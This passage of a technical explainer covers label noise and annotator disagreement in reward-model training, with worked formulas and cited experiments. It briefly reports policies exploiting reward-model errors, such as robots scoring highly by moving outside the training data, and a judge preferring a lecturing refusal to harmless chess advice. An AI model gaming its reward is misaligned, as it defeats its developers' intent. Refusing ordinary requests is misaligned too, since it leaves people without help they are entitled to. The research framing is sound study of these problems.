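| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The figures in the first column cover only pairs where most of the new annotators also rejected the original label. Most of those labels were simple mistakes. In one pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions, but the crowdworker chose the response that suggested board games again. The eight models unanimously rejected only 7 percent of the dataset's labels, so such mistakes would make up less than 5 percent of the dataset.

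Careless mistakes rarely caused the disagreements among the new annotators. Some disagreements were about criteria, such as whether a direct answer was better than a follow-up question. Others were about thresholds. For instance, two annotators might find both responses unhelpful, but one would still prefer the better-worded response while the other called both bad. These disagreements seem to come partly from annotators weighing criteria differently and partly from close calls. There were also disagreements about taste, such as whether to suggest going shopping or visiting a zoo, where the better suggestion depends on who is asking.

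Both the 64 percent and the 2 percent partly reflect how the team selected and labelled the pairs. Choosing labels that eight models reject is a good way to find obvious mistakes. People who must explain every choice probably make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers doing routine labelling. Each percentage comes from a few dozen pairs at most.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles covering helpfulness and harmlessness. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs in two safety datasets. Annotators who gave different weights to these principles would have reason to disagree only on those pairs.

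On other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. Annotators nevertheless chose the other response in 28.9 percent of these pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, and in 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and some are probably mistakes. But GPT-4o may have misjudged the principles, and the annotators may have cared about something not on the list. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

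### Scoring the criteria first

If annotators agree on the qualities of a response but weigh them differently, having them consider the same qualities before choosing may reduce disagreement. Quan tested this on 200 pairs of responses to creative and other writing requests, randomly split into two groups. Three annotators judged the first group directly. For the second, they scored each response on how well it followed the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic, and then gave an overall preference.

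Annotators agreed more often on the individual criteria than when they judged overall preference directly. This would happen if they weighted the criteria differently, although narrower questions may also just be easier. Agreement on the final choice rose too. Quan puts the gain at about 5 percentage points and says annotators worked about 10 percent more slowly. The slowdown is small because annotators spend most of their time reading the prompts and responses, which both methods require.

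Raising agreement from 70 to 75 percent would be worthwhile, since it would lower the implied flip rate from about 18 to 15 percent. But if each group had 100 pairs and agreement was around 70 percent, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so chance alone would often produce a gain about the size of Quan's. The annotators also judged different pairs with each method, so one group of pairs may have been easier.

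A shared bias also raises agreement, so higher agreement wouldn't prove that the labels were better. For example, annotators who have just scored five qualities may base their overall choice on those five and neglect others that readers value, such as humour.

### Training and checking annotators

Stiennon and colleagues put more effort into training labellers. They compared summaries themselves before writing the instructions, then paid new labellers to practise on a shared set. For some pairs, labellers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

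During the main work, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and discuss disagreements. Labellers could also raise difficult cases in a chat room or on video calls.

Adjusted for chance, agreement between their labellers and researchers was much higher than in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues. Training the labellers probably helped, but the models, the number of options and the rules for counting agreement also changed.

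Discarding labels after collection worked less well. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labels from labellers who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help either.

Developers also have to notice when an annotator stops paying attention. They usually have an expert label some of the same pairs and check how often the two agree, but this works badly on close calls. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer the first response in every pair, and that the expert and a careful annotator each choose it with 60 percent probability. They will agree 52 percent of the time, while someone picking at random will agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. If those probabilities rise to 95 percent, the careful annotator will agree with the expert about 90 percent of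 the time, which is easy to distinguish from random picking.

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four public datasets they studied, a developer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to separate fully careful annotators from slightly careless ones. They instead recommend secretly repeating some pairs to check whether the annotator makes the same choice. This can work even when the annotator's tastes differ from an expert's, but someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one would pass.

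### Combining people, language models and search

Annotators make some mistakes because they lack the knowledge to judge a response, and training on the guidelines won't fix that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools that the company Skywork AI gave annotators to help with this. For each pair of responses, language models first noted the kind of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that particular case. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

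The team tested parts of this procedure by having the same annotators relabel three similar subsets of data. A reward model trained only on the starting data averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and responses, to 72.1 when they also had the descriptions, and to 74.2 with the full procedure. Models trained on the three subsets before this relabelling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is well above that difference.

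When language models selected the extra training data without human help, the average improved by only 0.1 points. Human selection raised it 2.3 points above the starting model.

The paper also compares labelling methods by how often each matches the team's existing human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
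| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The "objective" column covers pairs whose labels the team considered uncontroversial, and the "subjective" column covers pairs whose labels people might dispute. Both columns measure agreement with reference labels, not accuracy against an independent truth. The annotators who produced those labels had used language models and search, which put people working without language models at a disadvantage.

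Adding language models to human annotation raised agreement with the reference labels by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 point on subjective ones. This makes sense if the tools mainly correct factual mistakes and don't change annotators' tastes. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added another 6 points on objective pairs and 7 on subjective ones. Those examples came from the same set of reference labels, so some of the gain may come from imitating the team's labelling habits.

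The figures probably overstate how well the methods would do on unselected data, because the team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where annotators couldn't decide, which removed many close calls. The team also acknowledges that detailed guidelines make labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

The effort took about nine months and involved fewer than 20 annotators. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

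### Treating disagreement as information

Removing all disagreement makes sense only if there is one right answer. Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers to agree with them, but they warn against using researchers' labels as the standard when people may want different behaviour from a model. They suggest that the people affected should help define good behaviour and do some of the labelling.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that an automated judge should predict how a population's preferences divide. Qualified people often disagree because they define a problem differently or apply different values. A majority label hides this disagreement, but a judge that predicts what share of people prefer each option can at least show that a choice is contested.

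Developers don't need many labels per pair to train such a judge. Li and colleagues had a language model state the probability p that a person would prefer response B, and rewarded it with

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the recorded label favours B and 0 if it favours A. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer B. A judge that always says 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for one that says 1 and 0.75 for one that says 0.5. Honest prediction of the share earns the most, even though the judge sees only one person's choice at a time.

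With this reward, a judge of 9 billion parameters predicted the shares on new pairs with a mean squared error of 0.076. Before training, the same model had an error of 0.126 when asked for its confidence. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities by a single number reduced the error to 0.084, so training added only a modest improvement. The improvement was larger for a second model of 7 billion parameters, which had an error of 0.117 with rescaling and 0.089 with training.

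The shares in these tests came from labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced while playing randomly chosen personas, not from human annotators. On human data, the 9-billion-parameter model matched the majority of three annotators 73 percent of the time, against 66 percent for GPT-4. But that result only shows how often a judge picks the majority's choice, not whether it can predict how a human population divides.

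The team also found that 50,000 pairs with one label each produced better judges than 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. That supports the common practice of collecting one label per pair, although the team also trained the two sets of judges differently.

The main objection to distributional judges is that training a policy still requires one score per response, and a chatbot has to give the user one answer. Li and colleagues note that a developer can turn a predicted share into a verdict by checking whether it is above 50 percent, but this discards the extra information. A developer could instead use the share to set the size of the reward, so that a response that takes a side on a contested question earns little extra reward.

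A well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model already reflects disagreement, because the reward gap between two responses shrinks as opinion becomes more evenly divided. A judge that directly predicts the share of annotators who prefer each response can also represent cyclic preferences, because those shares don't have to fit a single scale. But training a policy on one score per response requires putting the responses back on a single scale.

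### When groups want opposite things

Combining all annotators' preferences into one scale can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose that in the bakery question, 60 percent of annotators want frank advice and 40 percent want encouragement. They now compare three responses, including one that balances the risks with encouragement.

| Response | Score for the frank-advice group (60%) | Score for the encouragement group (40%) | Weighted average |
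|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Warm | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The frank-advice group ranks the responses blunt, balanced, warm, while the encouragement group ranks them warm, balanced, blunt. Averaging the two produces balanced, blunt, warm, which matches neither group's ranking.

A reward model trained on the pooled labels would also learn this order. If each group chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, 54 percent of labels will favour the balanced response over the blunt one, 60 percent will favour blunt over warm, and 68 percent balanced over warm.

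The result here is a reasonable compromise, but that depends on the scores. If each group gives the balanced response only 1 point, its average falls to 1.0 and it comes last, although both groups still rank it second. The warm response moves up to second, even though 60 percent of annotators like it least.

Pooling also makes people seem nearly indifferent when groups actually have opposing preferences. In the original example, the frank-advice group picks the blunt response 73 percent of the time and the encouragement group picks the balanced one 95 percent of the time, but the pooled split is 54–46 in favor of the balanced response. Even a judge that predicted this split perfectly would not reveal the conflict. To find it, a developer would have to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person or group to see a pattern.

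A developer could use that information to train a reward model that takes the user into account. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest personalised reward models as future work, because a single model may favour some kinds of response over others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* moves towards this by giving the reward model facts about the user along with the question. If a chatbot has no information about what kind of advice the would-be baker wants, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

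## What label noise does to a trained reward model

The harm wrong labels do to a reward model depends on how they are distributed. Errors spread evenly over the data mostly narrow the gaps between scores and make each label less informative. Errors that favour one kind of answer can train the model to score that kind too high, and more labels with the same bias reinforce the error.

### How random errors shrink the reward gap

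The simplest case is uniform noise, in which every label in a dataset has the same probability e of being flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) and other papers assume this kind of noise.

Suppose that a share p of people prefer response A to response B. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label is intact, or if the annotator preferred B and the label is reversed. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

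(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a share p of people prefer one response to another and each label is flipped with probability e, the share of labels favouring that response is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Subtracting one half from this share gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½). When e is below one half, noise moves the share towards 50 percent but not past it. The response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels, so a reward model with enough data can learn the right order.

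Label noise shrinks the reward gap between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favor the preferred response. Without noise, a response that 90 percent of people prefer should score 2.20 points above its rival. If annotators agree 75 percent of the time, the flip rate is about 15 percent, the preferred response gets only 78 percent of the labels, and the gap falls to 1.28. If they agree 60 percent of the time, it gets 68 percent of the labels and the gap falls to 0.75.

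| Share who prefer A | Gap with clean labels | Gap at 75% agreement | Gap at 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.71 | 0.94 |

These figures treat all disagreement between annotators as random error. If some of it reflects real differences in taste, the flip rate is lower and the gaps shrink less.

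Label noise shrinks large reward gaps the most, because even a response that everyone prefers wins only a share 1 − e of the labels. The gap can't exceed 1.76 at 75 percent agreement or 0.96 at 60 percent. With clean labels, a 99 percent preference produces a gap 11 times as large as a 60 percent preference. At 60 percent agreement, the ratio falls to about 5. A developer can offset the overall shrinkage by weakening the KL penalty during policy training, but that doesn't restore the ratio of large gaps to small ones.

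Because the shrinkage is uneven, noisy labels also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that A should score 2.20 above B, and B 2.20 above C, so that A should score about 4.4 above C. With a flip rate of 15 percent, the labels imply gaps of 1.28, 1.28 and 1.70. The first two gaps add up to 2.56 rather than 1.70, so no set of scores can match all three, and training produces a compromise. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the compromise still ranks the responses correctly.

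### How many more labels are needed

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer the first response in a certain kind of pair. A developer needs about 400 clean labels for the majority to be two standard errors away from an even split. If annotators agree with each other 75 percent of the time, the first response wins 53.5 percent of labels, and the developer needs about 800. At 60 percent agreement, it wins 52.2 percent, and the developer needs about 2,000. These labels can come from many similar pairs, since a reward model can learn from all of them.

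For near-even pairs like these, noise multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2e but hardly changes how much the labels vary by chance. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so each noisy label carries a fraction

(1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1

of the information in a clean one, where A is the agreement rate. This fraction is one half at 75 percent agreement and one fifth at 60 percent. It is also the kappa of a balanced two-way choice, which gives that statistic a practical meaning.

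Noise makes it even harder to estimate the size of the gap between two responses when the preference is clear. If 90 percent of people prefer one response, estimating the gap as precisely as with clean labels takes about 4 times as many labels at 75 percent agreement and 12 times as many at 60 percent. Finding out which response is better still takes fewer than 30 labels, even at 60 percent agreement.

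*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When preferences are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. When the model's internal representations separate preferences well, errors can stay near zero until the flip rate is close to one half.

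Im and Li tested this on statements that did or didn't express a given trait. Llama-3.1-8B separated statements about one trait more than three times as widely as statements about another. As the flip rate rose, its accuracy declined sooner on the less separated trait. An instruction-tuned version separated both traits more widely and was more robust, and a smaller model did worse on both measures. Judging such statements is simpler than comparing two long answers, so the results are better evidence for the theory than for how much noise a chatbot's reward model can withstand.

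Clear preferences also help a model pick the best response when its scores are inaccurate. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the reward lost by choosing the wrong response. Reducing the squared error of the scores by a factor of 100 lowers this limit by a factor of about 5 if nothing is assumed about how clear preferences are, and by a factor approaching 100 if people nearly always have a clear favourite.

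### When the flip rate depends on the response

Real labelling errors are probably more common on some samples than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference noise typically depends on the sample, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise models the flip rate as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate. Consistent with this, the OpenAI researchers agreed on 80 percent of easy summary comparisons but only 65 percent of hard ones.

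If the flip rate varies but stays below one half on every pair, most labels still favor the right response, but reward gaps are no longer comparable between pairs with different flip rates. Suppose annotators reverse 10 percent of labels on casual chat and 30 percent on code. A response that 90 percent of people prefer would then score 1.52 points above the alternative in chat but only 0.66 above it in code. A policy trained on both would earn more than twice as much reward for the improvement in chat, even though people's preferences are equally clear in both categories.

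Label noise does more damage when the flip rate on some pairs is above one half. Suppose that 10 percent of pairs contain a confident but false answer, which annotators choose 80 percent of the time, and that they err on only 5 percent of the other pairs. The average flip rate is 12.5 percent, and two annotators agree 88 percent of the time, well above the usual range. But the true answer wins only about 20 percent of the labels on the misleading pairs, so the reward model will rank those pairs wrongly even with unlimited data. If the flip rate were instead 28 percent on every pair, unlimited data would lead the model to rank every pair correctly.

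Majority voting makes this bias worse. If annotators independently choose the false answer 80 percent of the time, a majority of three will choose it about 90 percent of the time.

Annotators commonly favour whichever response appears first, but developers can easily neutralise this bias by randomising the order. Suppose an annotator errs on 30 percent of pairs when the better response is second and on 10 percent when it is first. With random ordering, every pair has a flip rate of 20 percent. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under random ordering, this uneven noise is equivalent to uniform noise for the training objective. Shuffling can't remove a bias towards long or confident answers, because a response keeps those qualities in either position.

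### Experiments that reverse labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested the effect of uniform noise by reversing labels in four public datasets, using four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They reported that accuracy was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels were reversed. The table gives each model's accuracy on each dataset with 30 percent of labels reversed, as a percentage of its highest accuracy on that dataset.

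| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. UltraFeedback contains labels from a language model, LMSYS contains votes from users of a public chatbot comparison site, and SafeRLHF is PKU's safety dataset.

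Most of the losses are modest, but "unaffected" is too strong. Reporting results as percentages of the highest accuracy also makes them look better than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's highest accuracy was 70 percent, guessing would score 71 percent of that. Llama2-7B's 78.9 percent on HH-RLHF would then be an accuracy of 55 percent, so the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Even the best result in the table would be a drop from 70 to about 67 percent.

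The label-information factor explains some of the differences. Reversing 30 percent of labels leaves each label with about 16 percent of its previous information on close pairs. Shen and colleagues found that 10 to 25 percent of the pairs in datasets such as HH-RLHF were enough to reach 95 percent of full accuracy, while SafeRLHF needed at least half. Noise should therefore do more damage on SafeRLHF than on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, as it did with all four models. It should do about as much damage on HH-RLHF as on those two, but it did more with three of the four models. Llama2-7B's large loss on HH-RLHF may reflect overfitting to the reversed labels or an unlucky training run.

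The added errors also came on top of existing ones. If a dataset already has a flip rate e₀ and a researcher reverses a further share f at random, the combined flip rate is

e₀ + f − 2e₀f

If 25 percent of the original labels are wrong, reversing a random 30 percent of all the labels raises the share of wrong labels to 40 percent. A flat accuracy curve therefore shows that extra random noise does little harm to a model trained on already noisy data. It can't show how much better the model would be with clean data, or whether the original labels contain a shared bias that affects every model in the experiment.

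HH-RLHF's original labels appear to be noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new annotators agreed with them only 56.1 percent of the time. If the new and original annotators were equally reliable, each would have been wrong about 33 percent of the time. *RLTHF* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and reversed the 25 percent of labels that conflicted with the model's scores. A policy trained on the revised labels beat its starting model 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for one trained on the original labels. The same procedure on a summarisation dataset raised the win rate only from 59.4 to 60.2 percent. The revisions probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, although labels that agree with a reward model may just be easier to learn from.

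Noisy test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. If 25 percent of test labels are wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90 to 80 percent would be measured as a fall from 70 to 65 percent.

As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula for shrinking gaps implies. The models became less confident but kept most of their rankings, so accuracy changed much less than the scores did.

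Reversing 30 percent of the labels improved calibration on RewardBench for a model trained on UltraFeedback. The average difference between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model had been overconfident on these pairs and the noise lowered its confidence. This is not a good reason to want noisy labels, since better calibration doesn't mean the model ranks responses better.

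### Which categories withstand noise

In the same experiments, accuracy on RewardBench's chat and safety categories barely changed until 40 percent of labels were reversed. Most of the models were too weak on the hard chat and reasoning categories to show the effect of noise.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give results for all four categories. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each pair on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method learns the cut-off points between levels along with the scores. They then replaced some labels with random ones and trained again.

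Replacing a label with a random draw from seven levels favours the wrong response three times in seven, favours the right one three times in seven, and produces a tie one time in seven. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses about 21 percent of all labels and turns another 7 percent into ties. This weakens the overall preference in the data for the better response as much as reversing 25 percent of the labels would.

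| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| All | 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

When half of the labels were random, accuracy fell by 2 points on safety and by more than 18 on reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. This would fit the theory, since ranking responses takes fewer labels when most people prefer the same one. Safety accuracy also fell fairly little on RM-Bench, from 87.3 to 82.6 percent. Maths and code accuracy barely changed on that benchmark, but they started at only 56 and 52 percent, so they had little room to fall.

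The reasoning figures are too erratic for a precise comparison. A model trained entirely on random labels got 66.8 percent of reasoning pairs right, better than the model with half its labels intact. Some feature unrelated to the labels, such as length or format, may happen to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones in that category. The evidence that safety performance withstands moderate noise is more convincing, because the result appears on both benchmarks and in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

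A second test in the paper moved labels up or down by one level, with equal probability. A move of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. Even when every label was subject to this change, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent without noise. This shows that the model tolerates imprecise ratings of preference strength. The paper calls the noise "systematic" and concludes that the learned cut-offs absorb systematic biases, but this experiment didn't test a bias that pushes labels in one direction, such as a preference for longer answers.

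### Training on easy and hard comparisons

If disagreement is a sign of noise, training only on pairs with high agreement should help. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from pairs that more than one annotator had labeled. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a range of agreement levels, and one a random selection.

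They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of the four sets and tested the models on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate and improved fastest, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

Low-agreement pairs gave a poor result because their labels are unreliable. One pair in the data had 11 votes for each summary, so any label on it is arbitrary. The highest-agreement pairs have reliable labels but may teach the model little. One of them received 22 votes to none, and its losing summary was visibly confused. Once a reward model gives the better response in such a pair a high probability, the pair has almost no further influence on training. Pairs with a real but modest difference can teach it distinctions that the obvious ones don't.

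Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
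| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a range of agreement did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to measure automatically. The highest-agreement set did much better than it on factual consistency, and the two sets had almost identical averages across the four qualities. The random set had the highest average.

Finally, they trained a small summarisation policy with each reward model and measured how closely the wording of its summaries matched that of reference summaries. The reward model trained on data with a range of agreement produced the best policy on all three versions of this measure before overfitting began, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data produced the worst. With the highest-agreement reward model, two of the three scores didn't improve. Overlap with a reference is only a rough guide to what readers prefer.

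The paper acknowledges that the random set was similar in composition to the one with a range of agreement, but the models trained on them had correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 with experts' ratings of factual consistency. If such similar sets can produce such different models, some of the differences between the other sets may also be due to chance. There is good evidence that a developer shouldn't train only on near-ties, but weaker evidence that a deliberate mixture works better than the clearest pairs.

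*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The authors trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to remove pairs with small reward gaps, and trained again on the rest. They report that the smaller dataset produced better-aligned policies. The new reward models also had higher "calibrated accuracy", but that metric is computed from the models' own reward gaps, so it can rise simply because the gaps are wider.

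Differences in the labels may explain the conflict. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. It matched the human label 83 percent of the time on the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the 20 percent with the smallest, so many of the labels in that second group were probably little better than guesses. Gooding and Mansoor used summary comparisons labeled by several people, which makes it easier to distinguish a modest preference from an even split. A developer can't do that with one label per pair. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes up to 97 labels to estimate the share of people who prefer a response, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence.

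In an experiment that complicates this account, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 percent of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest gaps or the 30 percent with the largest. Reversing the small-gap pairs led a model of 86 million parameters to rank 40 percent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23 percent for the large-gap pairs. A model of 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. If opinion on the small-gap pairs is nearly even, the opposite should happen, because reversing their labels should change little while reversing clear preferences should do great harm. Uniform-noise theory doesn't explain the result. It comes from a single dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that errors on close calls are harmless.

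### Why noise can seem both harmless and ruinous

Shen and colleagues describe preference datasets as "extremely noise invariant", while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models memorise erroneous patterns, which the policy then exploits. The two claims are compatible, because the evidence for tolerance comes from measuring pairwise accuracy under random label errors. Such errors mostly change the size of the gap between two responses' rewards, and pairwise accuracy changes only when their order does.

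Wu randomly reversed up to half of HH-RLHF's labels and measured the effect on accuracy and the average reward gap. The smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy with 10 percent of labels reversed, and its accuracy stayed above 61 percent with 30 percent reversed. But its average reward gap halved with about 16 percent of labels reversed. The larger model's gap halved with about 33 percent reversed.

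The shrinkage formula predicts that gaps will halve at a flip rate of 25 percent on near-even pairs, and at 19 percent on pairs where nine in ten labels originally favoured one response. The smaller model's result is close to this, but the larger model's gaps persisted at higher flip rates than the formula predicts. The formula assumes a model fits the labels perfectly, which may not happen in a single pass over the data.

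The smaller model showed little sign of having memorised the wrong labels. As Wu reversed more labels, the model made fewer confident correct predictions but no more confident wrong ones. But both models trained for only one pass over the data, and a model that sees the same wrong labels many times has more opportunity to learn them.

Random errors also changed some rankings. With 30 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 20 percent of test pairs differently than it did when trained on the original labels. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, even though the added errors didn't favour long answers.

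A reward model with high test accuracy can also have faults that appear only when a policy is trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, added several kinds of noise to preferences in simulated robot tasks, including reversing 10 percent of labels at random. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots trained on them performed far worse. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 percent accuracy that had trained on less data. The noisy reward models were accurate in situations like those in their training data, but the robots earned high scores by moving into situations the data hadn't covered.

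## How training on several categories changes accuracy on each

A reward model trained on both code and casual chat uses the same parameters to score both. Every adjustment that makes its chat scores more accurate therefore also changes its code scores, which may become more or less accurate.

### One training step on a mixed loss

Developers usually train on several categories by pooling the pairs, which amounts to minimising a weighted sum of the categories' losses. The weight λ of a category is its share of the data. Its gradient g records how quickly its loss would rise as each parameter of the network increased, and a training step moves the parameters a short distance against the combined gradient. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, give a formula for what one such step does to each category. For two categories, A and B, and a learning rate of η, it reduces to

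change in A's loss ≈ −η × (λ_A × |g_A|² + λ_B × g_A · g_B)

The term |g_A|² is a squared length and can't be negative, so A's own data always pushes A's loss down. The inner product g_A · g_B, the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries, can have either sign. Training on B lowers A's loss when the inner product is positive (positive transfer) and raises it when the inner product is negative (interference).

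Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, the weight on warmth and the weight on accuracy. The loss on casual chat falls fastest in the direction (2, 1), which increases the weight on warmth twice as much as the weight on accuracy. This direction is the negative gradient, and the inner product of two categories' gradients is the same if both are negated. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1 when half of the data is chat and half is from another category.

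| Category mixed with chat | Direction in which its loss falls | Inner product with chat | Change in chat's loss | Change in the other category's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Translation | (−1, 2) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Code review | (−4, 1) | −7 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

Training on health advice improves accuracy on chat, while training on translation affects chat only by taking up half the data. In code review, warmth is a misleading sign of quality, and the training step that improves accuracy on code review reduces it on chat. The average of the two losses still falls by 0.20, so a developer who watches only the average won't notice that chat got worse.

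A step on chat alone would have lowered chat's loss by 0.50, slightly more than the mixture with health advice did. Even a helpful category can therefore slow progress on chat if its pairs replace chat pairs. It is more likely to help when a developer adds its pairs to the existing chat data and trains for longer. Some of the experiments below replaced pairs, and others added them.

The formula describes a single small step, but gradients change during training, and a lower loss on the training pairs doesn't guarantee better rankings on new ones. A single inner product for the whole network can also hide differences between its parts. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compared the gradients from chat and maths during mixed training and found that the frequency and size of conflicts varied substantially between parts of the network. *Local Conflict,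 Targeted Repair* (2026) likewise found both conflict and synergy when it compared categories module by module. Both papers measured gradients in policies. Most of the evidence of interference in reward models comes from measurements of accuracy.

### Why categories interfere

People can apply opposite standards to similar responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, Anthropic's early data. In one task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the reward model then learned to score lower. A polite refusal will usually be the lower-scored response in the first task and the higher-scored one in the second.

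These labels don't contradict each other, because the prompts differ. A reward model can satisfy both if it identifies the kind of request and applies the right standard, and Bai and colleagues suggest that theirs may have learned to do roughly this. Interference appears when the model misjudges the request. Su and colleagues gave a judge trained on maths, code and safety a question about the best way of "destroying" a chess opponent. It preferred a refusal with a lecture on sportsmanship to a short answer with sound chess advice. They picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

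Small models lack the capacity to keep several standards apart. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

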